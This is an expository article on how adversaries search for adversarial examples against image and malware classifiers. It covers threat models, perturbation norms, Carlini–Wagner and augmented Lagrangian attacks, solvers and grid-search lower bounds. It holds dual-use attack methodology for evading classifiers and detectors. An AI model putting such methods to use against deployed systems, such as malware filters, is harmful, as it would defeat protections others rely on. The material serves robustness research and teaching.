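# Guided and Non-Guided Search for Adversarial Examples: Grid, Random and Gradient-Based Methods

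## What the adversary searches for and what it can know

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it lies close to one the classifier labels correctly. A typical example is a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels as a dog after someone changes its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The adversary, who may be an attacker or an engineer testing their own system, has to search for such inputs. Search methods differ mainly in how much information from the classifier they use.

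Searching for failures can be useful even when nobody means harm. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) compares a system that fails once in a billion random cases with one that never fails. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure in the first system, so random testing can hardly tell the two apart, but a deliberate search for the failure might.

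The field began with spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled a spammer who knows everything about a filter and looks for the changes that take the least effort to make it label an email legitimate. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, soon dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge. These early filters were linear, meaning that they add up a weight for each word, and for some years researchers hoped that more complicated classifiers would be harder to evade. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, recount that in 2013 two researchers reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy had worked on only 0.025% of the malicious PDF files their non-linear detector was built to catch, and credited the non-linearity. The same year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, evaded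 non-linear classifiers by following the gradient, the direction in which a classifier's output changes fastest. At about the same time, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, fooled deep image networks and gave adversarial examples their name. Many later papers date the whole field from the 2014 conference version of that work, which Biggio and Roli object to with some justice.

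### Scores, labels and the decision boundary

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has a red, a green and a blue intensity between 0 and 1, so an image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The dimension d is how many of these numbers the search may vary. A greyscale digit of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528.

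The classifier is a function f that turns d numbers into K scores, one per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) attacks neural networks whose last step, called softmax, converts the raw scores (the logits) into K numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, so one can read them as probabilities.

Suppose a three-class network gives an image x the scores cat 0.60, dog 0.30 and truck 0.10, so the label is cat. The adversary adds a perturbation δ, a list of d small numbers, and submits x + δ. If the scores become 0.52, 0.38 and 0.10, the label is still cat, but cat's lead over dog has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.14. Cat and dog tie at 0.45 each, and a little further on the label becomes dog. The inputs at which the label switches make up the decision boundary. The boundary distance r is the Euclidean length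 of the smallest perturbation that moves x across it.

### Three ways to measure a perturbation

"Small" needs a number, and the literature mostly uses three. Take a perturbation of five inputs, δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0, 0).

- The ℓ0 norm counts the entries that are not zero. Here it is 2. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling δ does not double it, but everyone calls it one.)
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). Here it is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
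- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign. Here it is 0.4.

The choice of norm matters more than the toy example suggests. If one of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image changes from 0 to 1, all three norms equal 1. If every number changes by 1/255 instead, ℓ0 rises to 3,072, while ℓ2 falls to 0.22 and ℓ∞ to 0.004. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot record a step finer than 1/255, so these changes are as small as the format allows. Even so, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an image network of the time, mislabel images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

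An adversary usually has a budget ε, the largest perturbation allowed in a stated norm, and must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. For an image with d pixel values, an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to ε√d. When d = 3,072, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74.

None of these norms measures what a person sees, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. Carlini and colleagues call the ℓp setting "highly limited", but defend it on the grounds that a classifier that fails under such tiny perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. That seems right for images, but surviving an ℓp attack is little evidence that a classifier will withstand rotations, stickers or bad lighting. For malware, the size of the change hardly matters as long as the program still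 does its damage.

### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a wrong label that the adversary picked in advance. For the image above, an untargeted adversary can settle for dog, but one who wants truck has to raise its score from 0.10 to above both of the others, which normally takes a larger perturbation. The smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest targeted perturbation across all the wrong classes. Carlini and Wagner therefore leave out untargeted attacks, and report targeted results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one drawn at random.

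In older security work, a "targeted" attack is aimed at particular users or samples, so Biggio and Roli call attacks "error-specific" or "error-generic" rather than "targeted" or "untargeted". Their terms are clearer but didn't become standard. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "targeted" and "untargeted" in the sense given here.

### A linear classifier on 3,072 inputs

With two classes, there is only one wrong label, and the classifier needs only one score. The simplest such classifier computes g(x) = w·x + b by multiplying each of the 3,072 inputs by a weight, then adding the products and a constant b. If g(x) is positive, the label is "cat"; otherwise it is "not cat". The decision boundary is the flat surface where w·x + b = 0, and the boundary distance is r = |g(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

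Suppose every weight is either +1/√3072 or −1/√3072, which is about ±0.018. Then ‖w‖₂ = 1, and the score of an image equals its distance from the boundary. Suppose the image scores 0.5, so that r = 0.5. To reach the boundary, the adversary lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.009 and raises every other input by the same amount. Each change shifts the score by only 0.009 × 0.018 ≈ 0.00016, but the 3,072 changes together shift it by 0.5. A slightly larger perturbation flips the label. In ℓ∞ terms the perturbation is 0.009, or between two and three of the 255 brightness steps. (This assumes that no pixel starts so close to 0 or 1 that the change would push it out of range.) Changing only a few inputs is harder, because moving one input all the way from 0 to 1 shifts the score by just 0.018, so the adversary would need to change at least 28 inputs.

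Goodfellow and colleagues offered this arithmetic as a general explanation of adversarial examples. If the change per input and the average size of the weights are fixed, the effect on the score grows in proportion to the number of inputs. They argued that neural networks, though non-linear overall, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Real weights vary in size, so the smallest ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations differ. Still, unlike any deep network, this example has a known right answer of exactly 0.5, against which any search method can be checked.

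### What the adversary may know

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, describe an adversary by its goal, its knowledge and its capability to alter data. They divide the knowledge into five parts:

1. the training data;
2. the features, meaning the numbers that the classifier works on;
3. the learning algorithm and the kind of function it produces (a linear one, say);
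4. the trained parameters, such as w and b;
5. the feedback, for instance the label that comes back when the adversary submits an input. Each submission is a query.

For images, the features are the pixels, so everyone knows them. In other domains, not knowing the features can be the attacker's main obstacle. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that monitors programs as they run. An attacker who pads the file with code that never executes changes nothing the detector measures. They use this example to question the term "zero-knowledge attack". Someone attacking an animal classifier at least knows that it was trained on pictures of animals.

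An adversary with white-box access knows the model's parameters and usually everything else on the list. Black-box access means seeing only the model's answers to queries. NIST also has a gray-box category for cases in between, though *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) notes that work on adversarial examples seldom uses it.

Carlini and colleagues borrow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a defender should assume that the adversary knows how the defence works, because such details do not stay secret. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a slightly weaker requirement: any convincing evaluation must let the adversary know at least the architecture and the training algorithm, and make queries.

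The search depends on what the adversary can learn about a candidate input. The differences are easy to see on the linear classifier.

An adversary that knows the model's parameters can compute the gradient at any point without submitting inputs to the model. For a linear model w·x + b, the gradient with respect to x is w, so the adversary can read the whole gradient directly from the parameters.

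An adversary that can read the model's scores has a number to minimize. If it raises the first input by 0.1, the score moves from 0.5 to either 0.5018 or 0.4982, which reveals the sign of the first weight. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on blocking such attacks, describes the usual setting, in which the adversary can read the score of every class but cannot see the parameters or gradients, and can make only a limited number of queries. Some services return only the few highest scores.

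When the model returns only a label, the adversary learns almost nothing from the same query, because the label is "cat" both before and after the small change. A small change can alter the label only near the decision boundary, so the adversary must first get close to it. In the setting of *GuidedRay* (2026), a recent targeted attack, each query returns only a label, but the attacker starts with at least one genuine image of the target class, and so already has a point on the other side of the boundary.

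An adversary who cannot query at all may still train a substitute model on similar data and attack that.

| What the adversary has | What it learns about a candidate | What search this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Gradient, scores and label | Steps along the gradient |
| Answers with scores | How far each score moved | Minimising a numerical objective |
| Answers with labels only | Whether the label changed, yes or no | Feeling for the boundary |
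| Similar data, no answers | Nothing from the model itself | Gradient steps on a substitute model |

The first three rows are nested because an adversary with the parameters can compute the scores, and one with the scores can read off the label. An adversary who knows more can therefore still use every method available to one who knows less. This is consistent with the judgement in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) that attacks with scores are generally stronger than attacks with labels only. The nesting does not imply that a particular gradient method beats a particular score method on every model.

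### Guided and non-guided search

An adversary's knowledge limits what it can do, but it need not use everything it knows. Non-guided search tries candidates that are fixed in advance or drawn at random, such as a grid of evenly spaced perturbations or a series of independent random draws, without using the model's gradients or earlier answers. Guided search uses gradients or earlier answers to choose the next candidate. In practice, a search is non-guided if the adversary could have listed every candidate before learning anything about how the model responds. This includes random search, because the adversary could make all the draws beforehand.

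*SoK* (2026), a survey of adversaries who collude, makes a similar distinction under different names. It calls an adversary adaptive if it changes its queries after seeing the model's outputs, and non-adaptive if it does not. This doesn't match the distinction between guided and non-guided search exactly, because an adversary who follows the gradient of a substitute model offline and then submits the result counts as non-adaptive, even though gradients guided every step. Carlini and colleagues use "adaptive" differently, for an attack tailored to a particular defence.

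"Random search" is the most confusing term. Carlini and colleagues use it for brute-force random sampling, in which one draws many perturbations independently and checks whether any of them works. In optimisation, it has long meant making a random change to the current best candidate and keeping the change only if the objective improves. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) trace this procedure to Rastrigin in 1963 in *Square Attack*, and warn in a footnote that it is not random sampling inside the allowed region. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* uses a less misleading name for it, hill climbing.

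Accept-or-reject random search and random sampling both use random changes, but the first is guided because the model's earlier scores determine where each new change starts. If an image starts with a score of 0.5 on the linear classifier, a random change of Euclidean length 0.1 typically moves the score by about 0.002, say to 0.498. Accept-or-reject random search keeps that change and starts the next one from there. If the next score is 0.501, it discards that change and tries again from 0.498, so the score never rises. Random sampling applies each new perturbation to the original image, so it can't build on the drop to 0.498.

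## Finding an adversarial example as a non-linear programme

Guided and non-guided searches both try to solve the same optimisation problem, which can be written as a non-linear programme. Such a programme has an objective, which is a function to minimise or maximise, and constraints, which are equations or inequalities that any answer must satisfy. The answers that satisfy every constraint form the feasible set. A programme is linear if its objective and constraints involve only weighted sums of the variables, and non-linear otherwise. The adversary's variables are the d entries of the perturbation δ.

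### The smallest perturbation or the highest loss

For a classifier with any number of classes, let g(x) be the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. As with the linear classifier, the label is right while g is positive and switches where g reaches zero. The minimum-distance form looks for the shortest way there:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to g(x + δ) ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

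(At g = 0 two classes tie, so the adversary really has to go a hair further.) The maximum-loss form fixes the budget ε and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it:

maximise L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. Royer (2026), in *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks*, presents both forms and calls the minimum-distance one the original attack because Szegedy and colleagues used it. Most later work uses the maximum-loss form.

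With the usual norms, the maximum-loss form has a simple feasible set and a difficult objective, while the minimum-distance form has a simple objective and a highly non-linear constraint, as Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*. The original image satisfies the maximum-loss constraints, so the adversary can stop the search at any time and still have a feasible perturbation. In the minimum-distance form the original image is infeasible, so stopping early may leave the adversary with nothing usable.

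A perfect solution to the minimum-distance problem would also show whether an adversarial example exists within any given budget ε. If the smallest perturbation has length 0.5, no search can succeed with ε = 0.4, but a perfect search must succeed with ε = 0.6. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) therefore calls the minimum-distance problem more general and more difficult. Conversely, an adversary with a good maximum-loss method can run it at different budgets to estimate the smallest one that works.

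*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives practical support for the minimum-distance form. It uses the smallest distance found for each image to plot robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack, at every budget. Leaderboards usually report robust accuracy at only one budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 17 defended models moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking.

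The equivalence between the forms also depends on the loss. If L = −g, the loss reaches zero exactly when the label switches, but cross-entropy has no such threshold. For an image of a cat, scores of 0.40 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.30 for truck give a loss of 0.92 and the correct label, while scores of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 give a lower loss of 0.80 and the wrong label. An adversary who maximises cross-entropy can therefore choose an input that is still classified correctly over one that is misclassified.

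### The linear case by hand

A perturbation δ changes the score of the linear classifier by w·δ, which equals ‖w‖₂ ‖δ‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between δ and w. For a given length, the score falls fastest when δ points straight against w, so that cos θ = −1. The score has to fall by g(x), so the length must be at least g(x)/‖w‖₂. The perturbation that achieves this is

δ* = −g(x) w / ‖w‖₂², with length r = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

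In the running example, where the score and the boundary distance are both 0.5, this gives δ* = −0.5w. The maximum-loss form is just as simple to solve. Within an ℓ2 budget of ε, the adversary can lower the score to 0.5 − ε, so a budget of 0.3 can lower it only to 0.2, and the label stays "cat". Within an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the adversary lowers the score most by changing every input by ε. The score is then 0.5 − 55.4ε, which reaches zero at ε ≈ 0.009.

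Pixel limits can increase the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. If half the inputs are already at the end of their range and can't move in the useful direction, each of the other 1,536 must move by 0.018 instead of 0.009. The size of the smallest perturbation then grows from 0.5 to 0.71.

### What a neural network changes

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For a linear classifier, the inputs labelled "not cat" form a convex set because they are all the points on one side of a flat surface. Gradient descent on a convex problem always leads to the best answer. A neural network's decision boundary bends, so the inputs with a wrong label can form separate regions.

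One hidden unit is enough to cause trouble. Take a classifier with a single input z, starting at z = 0, and let

g(z) = 3 − z − max(0, −1 − 3z).

The score is 3 at the start and reaches zero at z = 3 and z = −2. The classifier mislabels inputs with z ≥ 3 or z ≤ −2 and labels those in between correctly, so the feasible set of the minimum-distance form is not convex. The nearest adversarial example is at z = −2, but the score at the start falls as z increases, so an adversary who follows the slope moves right and reaches z = 3. This point is a local optimum because every other feasible point near it is farther from the start, and searching nearby would not reveal the closer example at z = −2.

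The distance 3 is still useful because it proves that the boundary is no farther away than that. Scionis and colleagues make the same point about real networks, where the minimum-distance problem has no closed-form solution and each solver returns an upper bound on the true minimum. Exact solvers exist for small networks, but they require a lot of computation. The maximum-loss form has the same difficulty, and *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes it, too, as a non-convex optimisation.

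### Szegedy and colleagues: a penalty in place of the label

Szegedy and colleagues began with a targeted version of the minimum-distance form, in which x + δ must receive a chosen label l. Labels are discrete, so an optimiser has no useful gradient to follow. They addressed this problem in four steps.

1. They dropped the label constraint and added a penalty to the objective, which became c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l). The loss is large when the network gives label l a low probability, and c > 0 sets how much length matters against it.
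2. They kept the pixel limits as hard constraints, known as box constraints.
3. For a fixed c, they minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a method that estimates the curvature of the objective from its recent gradients and so takes better steps than plain gradient descent. The version they used respects the box.
4. They repeated this for different values of c, using a line search to find one that gave a small perturbation with the right label.

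The linear classifier shows what the line search is doing. If e^g/(1 + e^g) is the probability of "cat", the loss for the target "not cat" is log(1 + e^g). The best perturbation for each c still points against w, and only its length changes:

| c | Length of δ | Score afterwards | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | cat |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.41 | cat |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | tie |
| 0.4 | 0.91 | −0.41 | not cat |
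| 0.1 | 2.70 | −2.20 | not cat |

With c = 0.1, the adversary gets the wrong label, but the perturbation is more than five times as long as necessary. The paper specifies the minimum c that yields label l. This must be a slip, because c multiplies the length here, so the shortest successful perturbation comes from the largest c that still works.

Szegedy and colleagues note that the method would be exact for convex losses but is only approximate for neural networks. The claim about convex losses is only safe for two classes, because with more classes the loss doesn't determine the label, as in the example of the cat, dog and truck scores above.

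Although the method was approximate, it found an adversarial example for every image they tried on all the networks they studied. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units needed a root-mean-square change of 0.058 per pixel, which over 784 pixels is an ℓ2 norm of about 1.6. Linear classifiers needed 0.062, or 0.14 if heavy regularisation had kept their weights small, but that regularisation also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%. The amount of computation was a bigger problem than the approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues recall that training on these examples was impractical because it meant running a computationally intensive constrained optimisation inside the training loop.

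### Carlini and Wagner: a better penalty

Carlini and Wagner kept this plan and asked which penalty to use. They wanted a function h that is zero or below exactly when the input has the target label t, and they tried seven. Their choice compares the logits Z:

h(x′) = max(0, max over k ≠ t of Z_k(x′) − Z_t(x′)).

The function h measures how far the target class's score falls below the highest score among the other classes, and it is zero once the target's score is at least as high. The adversary then minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c·h(x + δ). The weight c now multiplies the label term instead of the length term, so a larger c gives more weight to reaching the target class.

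On the linear classifier, h is max(0, g). If c is below 1, the best perturbation has length c/2 and stops short of the boundary. If c is 1 or more, the best perturbation has length exactly 0.5, because the penalty reaches zero at the boundary and going farther would only add length. Cross-entropy stays positive beyond the boundary, so if c is too large, the perturbation overshoots.

In their comparison on MNIST with random target classes, the logit penalty always succeeded, with a mean ℓ2 norm of 3.47. Cross-entropy, the common choice until then, also always succeeded, but with a mean norm of 4.35. A penalty on the difference between probabilities instead of logits succeeded only 44% of the time.

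Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that one value of c has to work along the whole path from an image to an adversarial example. Along that path, the target's logit rises almost in a straight line, while its probability stays near zero for most of the way and then rises sharply. A penalty on the target's probability therefore has almost no slope at the start, and one such penalty needed a c of about a million on average. Once the slope appears, a c that large makes the penalty far outweigh the length term. They give the same explanation for cross-entropy, but it is less convincing there, because the slope of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is steepest when the target's probability is near zero.

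They also replaced the constraint that each pixel lie between 0 and 1. For each pixel they introduced a new variable v and set the perturbed pixel to ½(tanh v + 1). Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays between 0 and 1 for any v: v = 0 gives 0.5 and v = 1.1 gives 0.9. An optimiser that doesn't support constraints can then vary v freely. Clipping pixels after every step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps, and clipping inside the objective creates flat regions where the gradient is zero. In the experiments, the choice between these methods made little difference with the logit penalty, and clipping after every step did slightly better than tanh in the average case (3.41 against 3.47).

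The choice of c mattered more. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while values above 1 always succeeded but gave longer perturbations. This second result differs from the linear case because the problem is non-convex. A large c makes the first steps follow the steepest decrease in the penalty, regardless of the perturbation's length, and the search settles in a poor local optimum. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a 20-step binary search to find the smallest c that works. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) gives the loop in pseudocode. After each c, the loop stores the result only if it has the target label and is closer to the original than every earlier success. For each c, Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 iterations of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, for a total of 200,000 gradient steps per image and target. To lower the risk of a bad local optimum, they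 also suggest restarting from random points no farther from the original than the best example so far.

### Multipliers and the conditions for an optimum

The weight c is close to something much older in optimisation, the Lagrange multiplier. Joseph-Louis Lagrange's method combines the objective and the constraint in one function,

ℒ(δ, λ) = ‖δ‖₂² + λ g(x + δ), with λ ≥ 0,

where λ acts as a price on each unit of score still to be removed. For the linear classifier, setting the gradient with respect to δ to zero gives 2δ + λw = 0, so δ = −(λ/2)w. This reaches the boundary when λ = 1, which is the value of c at which Carlini and Wagner's penalty began to work. The multiplier also measures how much the constraint costs. If the adversary had to push the score down to −0.01 instead of 0, the smallest squared length would rise from 0.25 to 0.2601, or by roughly λ × 0.01.

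*Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025), a textbook, states the general principle: at a local optimum, no direction that stays feasible improves the objective. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions turn this into equations that a solver can check, provided the constraints are reasonably well behaved:

- The gradient of the objective plus λ times the gradient of the constraint is zero.
- The point is feasible.
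- The multiplier λ is not negative.
- Either the constraint holds with equality or λ is zero, a condition known as complementary slackness.

In the maximum-loss form, the last condition concerns the budget. *KoALA* (2025), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, writes it for an ℓ2 budget as λ(‖δ‖₂² − ε²) = 0. This means that either the perturbation uses the whole budget or the budget has no effect on the solution.

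We can use these conditions to confirm that a search has finished, but not that it has found the nearest example. In the one-input network above, z = −2 satisfies all four with λ = 2, and z = 3 satisfies them with λ = 6.

### Augmented Lagrangian attacks

A classical way to enforce a constraint is to add its squared violation, weighted by ρ/2, to the objective. On the linear classifier, the best perturbation then has length 0.5ρ/(2 + ρ), which is 0.25 for ρ = 2, 0.45 for ρ = 18 and 0.495 for ρ = 198. The length never reaches 0.5, so the label never changes. A very large ρ also makes the problem ill-conditioned, with an objective that is very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others.

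The augmented Lagrangian uses both the multiplier and the squared penalty. After each minimisation, the solver raises λ by ρ times the remaining violation. With λ starting at 0 and ρ fixed at 2, the first three lengths are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, and the gap to 0.5 halves each round. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes reduced ill-conditioning as the method's main advantage over the squared penalty alone.

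The augmented Lagrangian also helps with non-convex problems. Suppose a classifier has one input z, starting at 0, and the label changes where 1 − z³ ≤ 0, which means at z = 1. The multiplier that satisfies the KKT conditions there is 2/3. But the Lagrangian z² + (2/3)(1 − z³) has a local maximum at z = 1, so gradient descent moves away from the solution. Adding (ρ/2)(1 − z³)² with any ρ above 2/9 turns the maximum into a local minimum. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) generalises this. Under regularity assumptions, every strict local optimum of the constrained problem has some penalty weight above which the augmented function is strictly convex at that point. The method makes these local optima reachable but does not identify which is best.

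Rony and colleagues applied the idea to adversarial examples but found the textbook version too slow, because it solves a full minimisation before every update of the multiplier. Their attack, ALMA, updates the perturbation and the multiplier together at every step. This made the multiplier fluctuate, so they averaged it over recent steps. In one MNIST example, the averaging reduced the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also raises ρ by a fifth if the search has found no adversarial example and the constraint has stopped improving.

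On CIFAR-10, ALMA's median ℓ2 distance was 0.38 after 1,000 forward and backward passes through the network. A version of Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 0.40 after about 8,000, and running it ten times longer brought no improvement. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the medians were 0.35 for ALMA and 0.57 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. ALMA did less well in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Its ImageNet median was 12.1, while an attack built for specific norms reached 7.6. However, that attack failed on about 6% of images, and ALMA failed on none.

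The multipliers are most useful when the pixel box isn't the only restriction. In a loan application, the debt-to-income ratio must match the debt and income, and a perturbation that breaks this relation is easy to spot. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) add such relations as constraints of the form g_j(x + δ) ≤ b_j. They turn each inequality into an equation by adding a slack variable, a non-negative number equal to the gap between the two sides. Each equation has its own multiplier and penalty weight, so the adversary can enforce some relations more strictly than others. The solver then alternates between lowering the function in δ and raising it in the multipliers. When they searched for a single perturbation that works on many inputs, their attack success rate was 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than that of the strongest competing method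 on each dataset, and their method ran at least 45 times faster than the fastest competing method.

Other recent work changes the objective. *MiniFool* (2025), an attack for physics data, measures the change to each input relative to that input's measurement uncertainty, so a shift well within the error bars is penalised only lightly. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the largest change, because visible artefacts gather where pixels have changed by the full budget. It handles the budget through δ and the penalty through a second, dual variable, so each step needs only two simple projections.

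### General-purpose solvers

An adversary could also solve the whole programme with standard software. In *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints*, Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2025) did this with IPOPT, an interior-point solver. Such a solver approaches the boundary of the feasible set from inside and computes each step by solving a system of linear equations derived from the KKT conditions. They minimised the ℓ1 change to an MNIST digit, subject to the network giving the target class a probability of at least 0.6.

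The network can be given to the solver in two ways. The full-space version turns every neuron into a variable with its own constraints. It took 11,536 seconds on a network of 5 million parameters and ran past the five-hour limit on one with 18 million. The reduced-space version treats the network as a single function that returns values and derivatives. It took 10 seconds on the 5-million-parameter network, and 3 seconds on a graphics processor for one with 274 million. Both versions ended at a distance of 3.3 on the smaller networks. On the 5-million-parameter network, the full-space version stopped at 6.1 and the reduced-space version at 5.9, so at least the full-space result was only a local optimum.

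The impressive speeds are for small images. IPOPT uses second derivatives for every pair of inputs, which means about 307,000 numbers for a 784-pixel digit and about 11 billion for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. IPOPT also requires smooth functions, so Parker and colleagues trained networks without the max(0, ·) units that most image networks have used, which have a sharp corner at zero.

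Liang and colleagues chose PyGRANSO, a solver that can handle non-differentiable functions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, each with a lower and an upper limit. To reduce the number of constraints, they combined these limits into one, which requires the Euclidean length of the vector of violations to be zero. PyGRANSO stops when both the violation and the estimated distance from a KKT point are small, whereas the standard attacks stop after a preset number of steps, often while their results are still improving.

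The extra care helped little on familiar problems. On a CIFAR-10 model with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the solver reduced robust accuracy to 80.87%, against 80.92% for an automatically tuned form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats gradient steps and returns to the allowed set after each. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the solver did worse, reducing robust accuracy to 68.17% against PGD's 67.33%. It was also about ten times slower on such maximum-loss problems. The solver is more attractive for unusual distances, such as measures of perceptual similarity, where there is no known simple formula for returning to the allowed set.

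### Pixels are whole numbers

All these methods treat pixel values as continuous, but an 8-bit image file allows only whole-number brightness values. Requiring whole numbers turns the search into an integer programme, in which the feasible set is a lattice of separate points, so an adversary can't take arbitrarily small steps along the gradient.

On the linear classifier, the best continuous perturbation moves every input by 2.3 brightness steps. Rounding reduces this to 2 steps everywhere, the score stops at 0.065, and the label goes back to "cat". The best whole-number perturbation moves 923 of the inputs by 3 steps and the other 2,149 by 2. Requiring whole numbers therefore increases the perturbation's length only slightly here, from 0.5 to 0.510, but simple rounding doesn't find this solution.

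Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem first and round the result. If rounding spoils the attack, they search the lattice greedily, changing one pixel value at a time, and this search never failed in their experiments. They add that most earlier work had ignored rounding, which rarely affects the success of an attack that changes pixels by 10% of their range.

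## Grid search and how its cost grows with dimension

Grid search is the simplest non-guided search. The adversary chooses k evenly spaced values for each of the d numbers it may vary and submits all k^d combinations to the classifier. It keeps the combination with the highest loss, or stops at the first one that gets a wrong label. It can test the combinations in any order or all at once.

Whether grid search is practical depends almost entirely on the number of dimensions, d. If the adversary may shift an image horizontally and vertically and rotate it, five values for each shift and 31 for the angle give 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 candidates, which take very little computation to test. If the adversary may instead change each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, and tries only two values for each, the grid has 2^3072 candidates, or about 6 × 10^924.

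| Numbers to vary | 2 values each | 5 values each | 10 values each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 125 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,125 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.8 million | 10 billion |
| 784 | 10^236 | 10^548 | 10^784 |
| 3,072 | 6 × 10^924 | 10^2,147 | 10^3,072 |

Faster hardware only slightly increases the number of parameters a grid search can handle. At a million images per second, a grid with five values for each of 20 parameters would take three years, and adding one more parameter would increase that to 15 years.

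Suppose an adversary attacks the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs by raising or lowering every input by 0.01, slightly more than the 0.009 it needs. This gives a grid of 2^3072 candidates. The best one moves every input in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, which lowers the score from 0.5 to about −0.05. The label still flips if at least 2,922 of the inputs move in the right direction. About 10^259 candidates meet this condition, or one in 10^666 of the grid. An adversary who can read scores could instead change one input at a time and learn the sign of every weight from 3,073 queries, including one for the original image.

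### Why no method avoids the cost in general

That shortcut works because the classifier is linear. If the adversary knows much less about the function it is searching, the exponential cost is unavoidable, and this is a theorem. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, a lecture by one of the main figures in optimisation theory, assumes only that the function f is Lipschitz continuous. This means that there is a constant L such that moving a distance t changes f by at most Lt. The search takes place in a box where each of the d variables runs from 0 to 1, distance is the ℓ∞ norm, and each query returns only the value of f. To guarantee a value within ε of the true minimum, any method then needs at least

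N(ε) ≥ (L/2ε)^d

queries. The proof uses a "resisting oracle", which makes up the function while the method is searching it:

1. Divide the box into p^d equal cells, each with sides of length 1/p.
2. Answer every query with the value 0.
3. If the method stops after fewer than p^d queries, at least one cell contains no query. Let the function dip in that cell, at slope L, to −L/(2p) at the centre, and let it be 0 everywhere else. This function is Lipschitz and agrees with every answer.
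4. The method has seen only zeros and so has missed the minimum by L/(2p). Setting this equal to ε gives p = L/(2ε).

For an adversary, the dip is a region of misclassified inputs. If L = 1, p = 10 and every query returns a score of 0.04, the label is right at every queried point. The score in the one unvisited cell can still fall to −0.01, where the label is wrong. Ruling out such a region takes 1,000 queries with three variables and 10^3,072 queries with 3,072 variables.

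A uniform grid achieves the bound. If the adversary tests the centre of each cell, every point in the box is within 1/(2p) of a tested point, so the best value on the grid is within L/(2p) of the minimum. Nesterov concludes that the uniform grid is optimal in the worst case.

Grid search is the crudest method, but it is optimal here because choosing queries cleverly doesn't help against an oracle that always gives the same answer. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia likewise put the number of queries for Lipschitz functions at order 1/ε^d, which random or grid search already achieves and simulated annealing can't beat. Gradients wouldn't help either, because the function in the proof is flat wherever the method has looked, so every gradient would be zero. If gradient search succeeds on real networks, it must be because their loss surfaces are much easier to search than the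 worst Lipschitz function.
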